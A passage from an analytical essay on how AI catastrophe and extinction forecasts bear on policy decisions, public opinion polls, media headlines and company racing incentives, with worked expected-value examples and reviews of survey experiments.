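Neither the company nor the reviewer gave a probability for "low". That may be more honest than inventing one, but nobody can use the word in the calculation for the $50 million safeguard or easily say how much worse "low" is than "very low".

### Acting before proof

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't endorse any policy for resolving the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early with rules that may prove useless and waiting for proof while harm may occur.

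Whether to wait depends a great deal on whether the precaution can be undone. The safeguard that costs $50 million a year is easy to cancel, so a company that thinks the high and low risks equally likely should buy it now and keep looking for evidence. Suppose instead that the safeguard is a single purchase of $500 million, useful only until the end of a ten-year period. The expected saving is still $100 million a year if the risk is high and $20 million if it is low. The net gain over the ten years is then:

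| Decision | If the risk is high | If the risk is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | $500 million | −$300 million | $100 million |
| Learn the answer after one year, then decide | $400 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Learn the answer after three years, then decide | $200 million | $0 | $100 million |

Waiting is the better choice if the answer comes within three years. Disasters are too rare to provide that answer, so waiting for more evidence is reasonable only if someone is running the trials, collecting the incident reports or testing the safeguards that would supply it.

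### Are extinction probabilities any use for policy?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard forecasts of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, but nobody can check whether a forecaster who is good at ordinary questions is also good at this one. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on intuition isn't such a reason.

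One reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that turns down the $50 million safeguard is acting as if the safeguard would cut the risk by less than 0.5 percentage points. Earlier in 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander had argued that a number expresses a vague belief more clearly than a word like "unlikely", even when no formal model supports the number. That is a good reason to state probabilities in a debate, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to settle the debate.

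The essay's argument is also much weaker for harms smaller than extinction. Fraud losses have been recorded for a long time, and researchers can test parts of a bioterrorism model in a laboratory. SB 53 covers incidents with 50 casualties, which is far short of extinction. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about extinction can still use forecasts for most of the risks that current laws cover.

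A rough calculation suggests that disagreement about the probability of extinction from AI hardly affects the case for a law to reduce it. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each puts the loss at $80 quadrillion. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, a law that removed 1% of the risk would be worth $960 billion by the sceptics' estimate and $160 trillion by the concerned group's, so either estimate would justify a very expensive law.

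The result depends far more on whether the law removes 1% of the risk. It might remove none, or add to the risk by driving research to places with weaker rules, and there is even less evidence about the law's effect than about the risk itself. Advocates of a costly restriction would do better to argue about how it would work than to defend a particular probability of doom.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They developed this position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, and think how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on this than on AI's abilities. They want to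 reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Forecasts matter less for decisions about resilience, because many resilience measures have other benefits. Suppose the $50 million a year buys better backups for hospitals, which save $40 million a year in ordinary ransomware attacks. To cover the remaining $10 million, the backups need to cut the yearly probability of a $10 billion AI-enabled disaster by only 0.1 percentage points. Even the lower forecast predicts a larger cut, from 0.3% to 0.1%, so people who disagree fivefold about the risk can agree to buy the backups.

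Backups help a hospital because it can recover from an attack. If an AI system could kill most people before anyone had time to respond, resilience would help much less. A government worried about that would have to consider restricting AI development. Restrictions have few side benefits that would justify them on their own, so the decision would again depend on how likely the disaster is and how much the restrictions would reduce that likelihood.

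## How forecasts reach the public and what they change

A government that wants to restrict AI development needs voters to accept the drawbacks, so their views on how dangerous AI is matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the public's median estimate of the chance of a major AI-driven harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

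The public also expects AI to improve more slowly. In a survey a few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People who expect weaker AI have reason to expect less harm from it, which may explain part of the gap.

### Worry and probability

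Other polls seem to show that the public is very worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. It seems odd that the public gives only a 35% chance to a disaster that kills at least 50 people, since destroying humanity would also kill that many.

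However, the 35% is the median probability people gave, while the 53% is the share of people who chose certain words. Someone who thinks a 20% chance counts as "somewhat likely" could give both answers without contradiction. People may also have been thinking of humanity ending after 2050.

Small changes in the wording of a poll question can produce very different results. YouGov (2025) asked how concerned people were about AI ending the human race. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern that future AI could "potentially threaten" human survival.

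| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

It is much easier to agree that AI could threaten human survival than that it will probably cause extinction. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still be very concerned. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids suggesting an answer by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. In its latest US survey, 34% named AI or something similar.

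Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction treat AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI. About 2% thought extinction was likely and listed AI, so roughly 7% of those who expect extinction listed it, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had hardly any effect on how voters ranked AI.

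### What a forecast changes in an experiment

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of forecasts in a randomised experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a given year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A control group got no date. Participants then said how worried they were about losing their jobs and rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

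The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts together made people more concerned about unemployment but didn't change which policies they supported. Earlier dates generally didn't worry people more than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable. But with about 600 people per group, a significant result for 2060 alone doesn't establish that it worried people more than 2026 did.

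An evening of discussion may have a larger effect than a short text. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so other people might react differently. The change may also have faded within a week.

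AI experts also seem hard to persuade with short texts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that their beliefs didn't change significantly after brief readings on AI risk.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, and existential risk came last of the six themes. The researchers, who come from advocacy groups, conclude that campaigns should focus on jobs and children. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message might work better than no message. People may also be wrong about what would lead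 them to act.

Campaigners can also combine the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. The argument for safety rules that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes.

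### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

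The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophes.

One result did support the critics. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and that many tests would produce three or four "significant" results by chance even if none of the effects existed. After they adjusted for the number of tests, this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third study, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

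This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract individual readers. It doesn't show whether an editor with room for one AI story will choose one about extinction over one about a wrongful arrest, or whether a foundation will move its grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the effects on funding and regulators' attention an open question. Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the investment made people more worried about extinction.

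### Similar forecasts, different policies

People who make the same forecast can still want different policies. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's effects on the US economy (group sizes from Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

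The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts. If AI progressed rapidly, the experts expected the economy to grow by about 4% a year and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. The public supported these too, but also wanted a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Both groups had the same median growth forecast, so showing the public the experts' figure probably wouldn't bring their policy preferences closer. The groups may disagree about how well retraining works, or about who should pay when AI replaces workers. People who expect to lose their jobs also have more reason to want a guaranteed income than tenured economists do.

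Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. A forecast that gives only a date, like those in Menon and Zhang's experiment, therefore leaves out much of what experts disagree about.

### From the Delphi study to the headline

Forecasts often reach the public without their caveats. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote to their Delphi study that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to their severity scale could move some risks above or below it.

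IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) opens by saying that the panel "has found" a very real risk of an international catastrophe. The article is better than its headline, whose "could" would be true of any probability above zero. It defines a catastrophe, including the $100 billion threshold, and explains that precautions would lower every risk. But it doesn't say that the estimates above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks assume no new precautions, or that they are averages of very different opinions.

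The researchers made misreading easier by putting such an important caveat in a footnote. Their 95% confidence interval for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, only indicates how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. A reader might also mistake it for the range that contains the true risk, which could be far outside it if all the experts shared a mistaken assumption.

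Headlines can also misstate who made a forecast and when the harm is supposed to happen. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company, said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Chen's (2026) article reports the two statements separately, but its headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, merges them. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4%, less than half the headline's figure.

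The same thing happens to polls. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in mid-September about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes what appears to be the same poll, but uses the word "fear". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) uses the stronger word "terrified".

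### Better ways to report a forecast

Writers can prevent some of these mistakes by printing numbers beside words such as "likely." The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers often took such words to mean something closer to even odds, but came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were printed beside the words.

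Many readers find "about 1 in 5" easier to picture than 21.5%, and it doesn't suggest that anyone knows the risk to a tenth of a percentage point. But people can respond very differently to odds and percentages, so printing both is safer.

When a forecast depends on a condition, the condition belongs in the same sentence as the number. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI if AI progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. A headline that gave only the first figure would leave out that AI's share of the risk is about half as large if progress is slow.

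Experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020 suggest that forecasters lose little of their readers' trust when they admit uncertainty by giving a numerical range. Forecasters should also say what the range covers, such as the middle half of the experts' answers.

An article on the Delphi study could have begun: "AI specialists estimate on average that, without new precautions, there is about a 1-in-5 chance (21.5%) that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by September 2030. With practical precautions, they put the chance at about 1 in 8 (12%). Their estimates vary widely." A headline couldn't fit all of this, but it could include "without new precautions."

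### The warnings of September 2026

Warnings about AI got unusually wide attention in September 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that the researcher, Coxon, left after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Within days, the heads of both companies also issued warnings, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of "serious" risks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI could go "very badly".

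The warnings clearly influenced what journalists wrote about and what pollsters asked. Quinnipiac's September release begins by mentioning them. It is much harder to show that the warnings changed people's minds.

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the warnings, which provides the best available comparison. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, 53% did. Two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by four points through chance, so the two-point drop is no sign of a change. But the question was about daily life, and people who had become afraid of extinction might still find AI useful for everyday tasks.

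The polls about extinction used different questions before and after the warnings, so comparing The Argument's 27% in June with Quinnipiac's 73% in September would mostly measure the difference in wording. Even with identical wording, opinion can move a lot without such warnings. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43%.

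Support for caution was already high. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and 86% told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. A warning therefore has little room to increase support, but much more room to change how important people think the issue is. The 6% who listed AI as a top issue in June would be a useful baseline for measuring that change.

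Longer trends in public concern about AI are mixed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, finds that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, much as in 2023. Concern has risen among young adults, who worry about jobs. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that 61% of liberals have this worry, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Political loyalties may therefore affect how people respond to warnings about AI. There was already a party gap in early 2026, when YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about some technology ending humanity.

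A clear rise in concern could also have had other causes. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came out less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and people may have reacted to the break-in itself. To separate the effects of the break-in and the resignation, a pollster would have had to ask the same people the same question in the first week of September and again two weeks later.

In November, eight weeks after the resignation, Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale (November 2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children had also done best in the message test a year earlier, so the warnings may not have influenced the candidates' choice of topics. Transformer (November 2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI didn't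 seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election result doesn't show whether the warnings made the new Congress more willing to act on AI.

### Side effects of publishing forecasts

If a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is accurate, there is a 90% chance that people will survive the decade and remember the forecast as a false alarm. With five independent warnings of 10%, there is a 59% chance that none of the predicted events will happen. The public might then ignore a sixth warning that deserved attention. So far there is little sign of this with AI, since Pew's measure of concern has held steady through three years of warnings. But the average could stay steady even if some people were losing interest while others grew more worried.

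People may also suspect a forecaster's motives. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. A company leader who warns that AI is dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful, and may hope for rules that burden smaller rivals. Suppose (with invented numbers) that such a leader would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that to only about 13% after hearing the warning.

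A resignation looks more convincing because the person gives up a job. If a given employee were four times as likely to resign in alarm when the danger was real, that resignation would raise a 10% estimate of the chance that the danger is real to about 31%. But a company with thousands of employees may well have someone who resigns in alarm whether or not the danger is real, so a single resignation is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, and the share of safety staff who leave would be more informative.

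Forecasts of rapid progress could also make companies race. Suppose a company is considering six months of extra safety tests. If it thinks its closest rival is two years behind, it can run the tests and keep its lead. If a new forecast convinces it that the rival will catch up in three months, it would lose that lead by running the tests, so it may skip them. The rival may read the same forecast and hurry too. A forecast of danger could have the opposite effect, and *AI 2027* predicted both rapid progress and danger. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Forecasts may matter less here than products, because a company can tell it is behind when a rival releases a better model.
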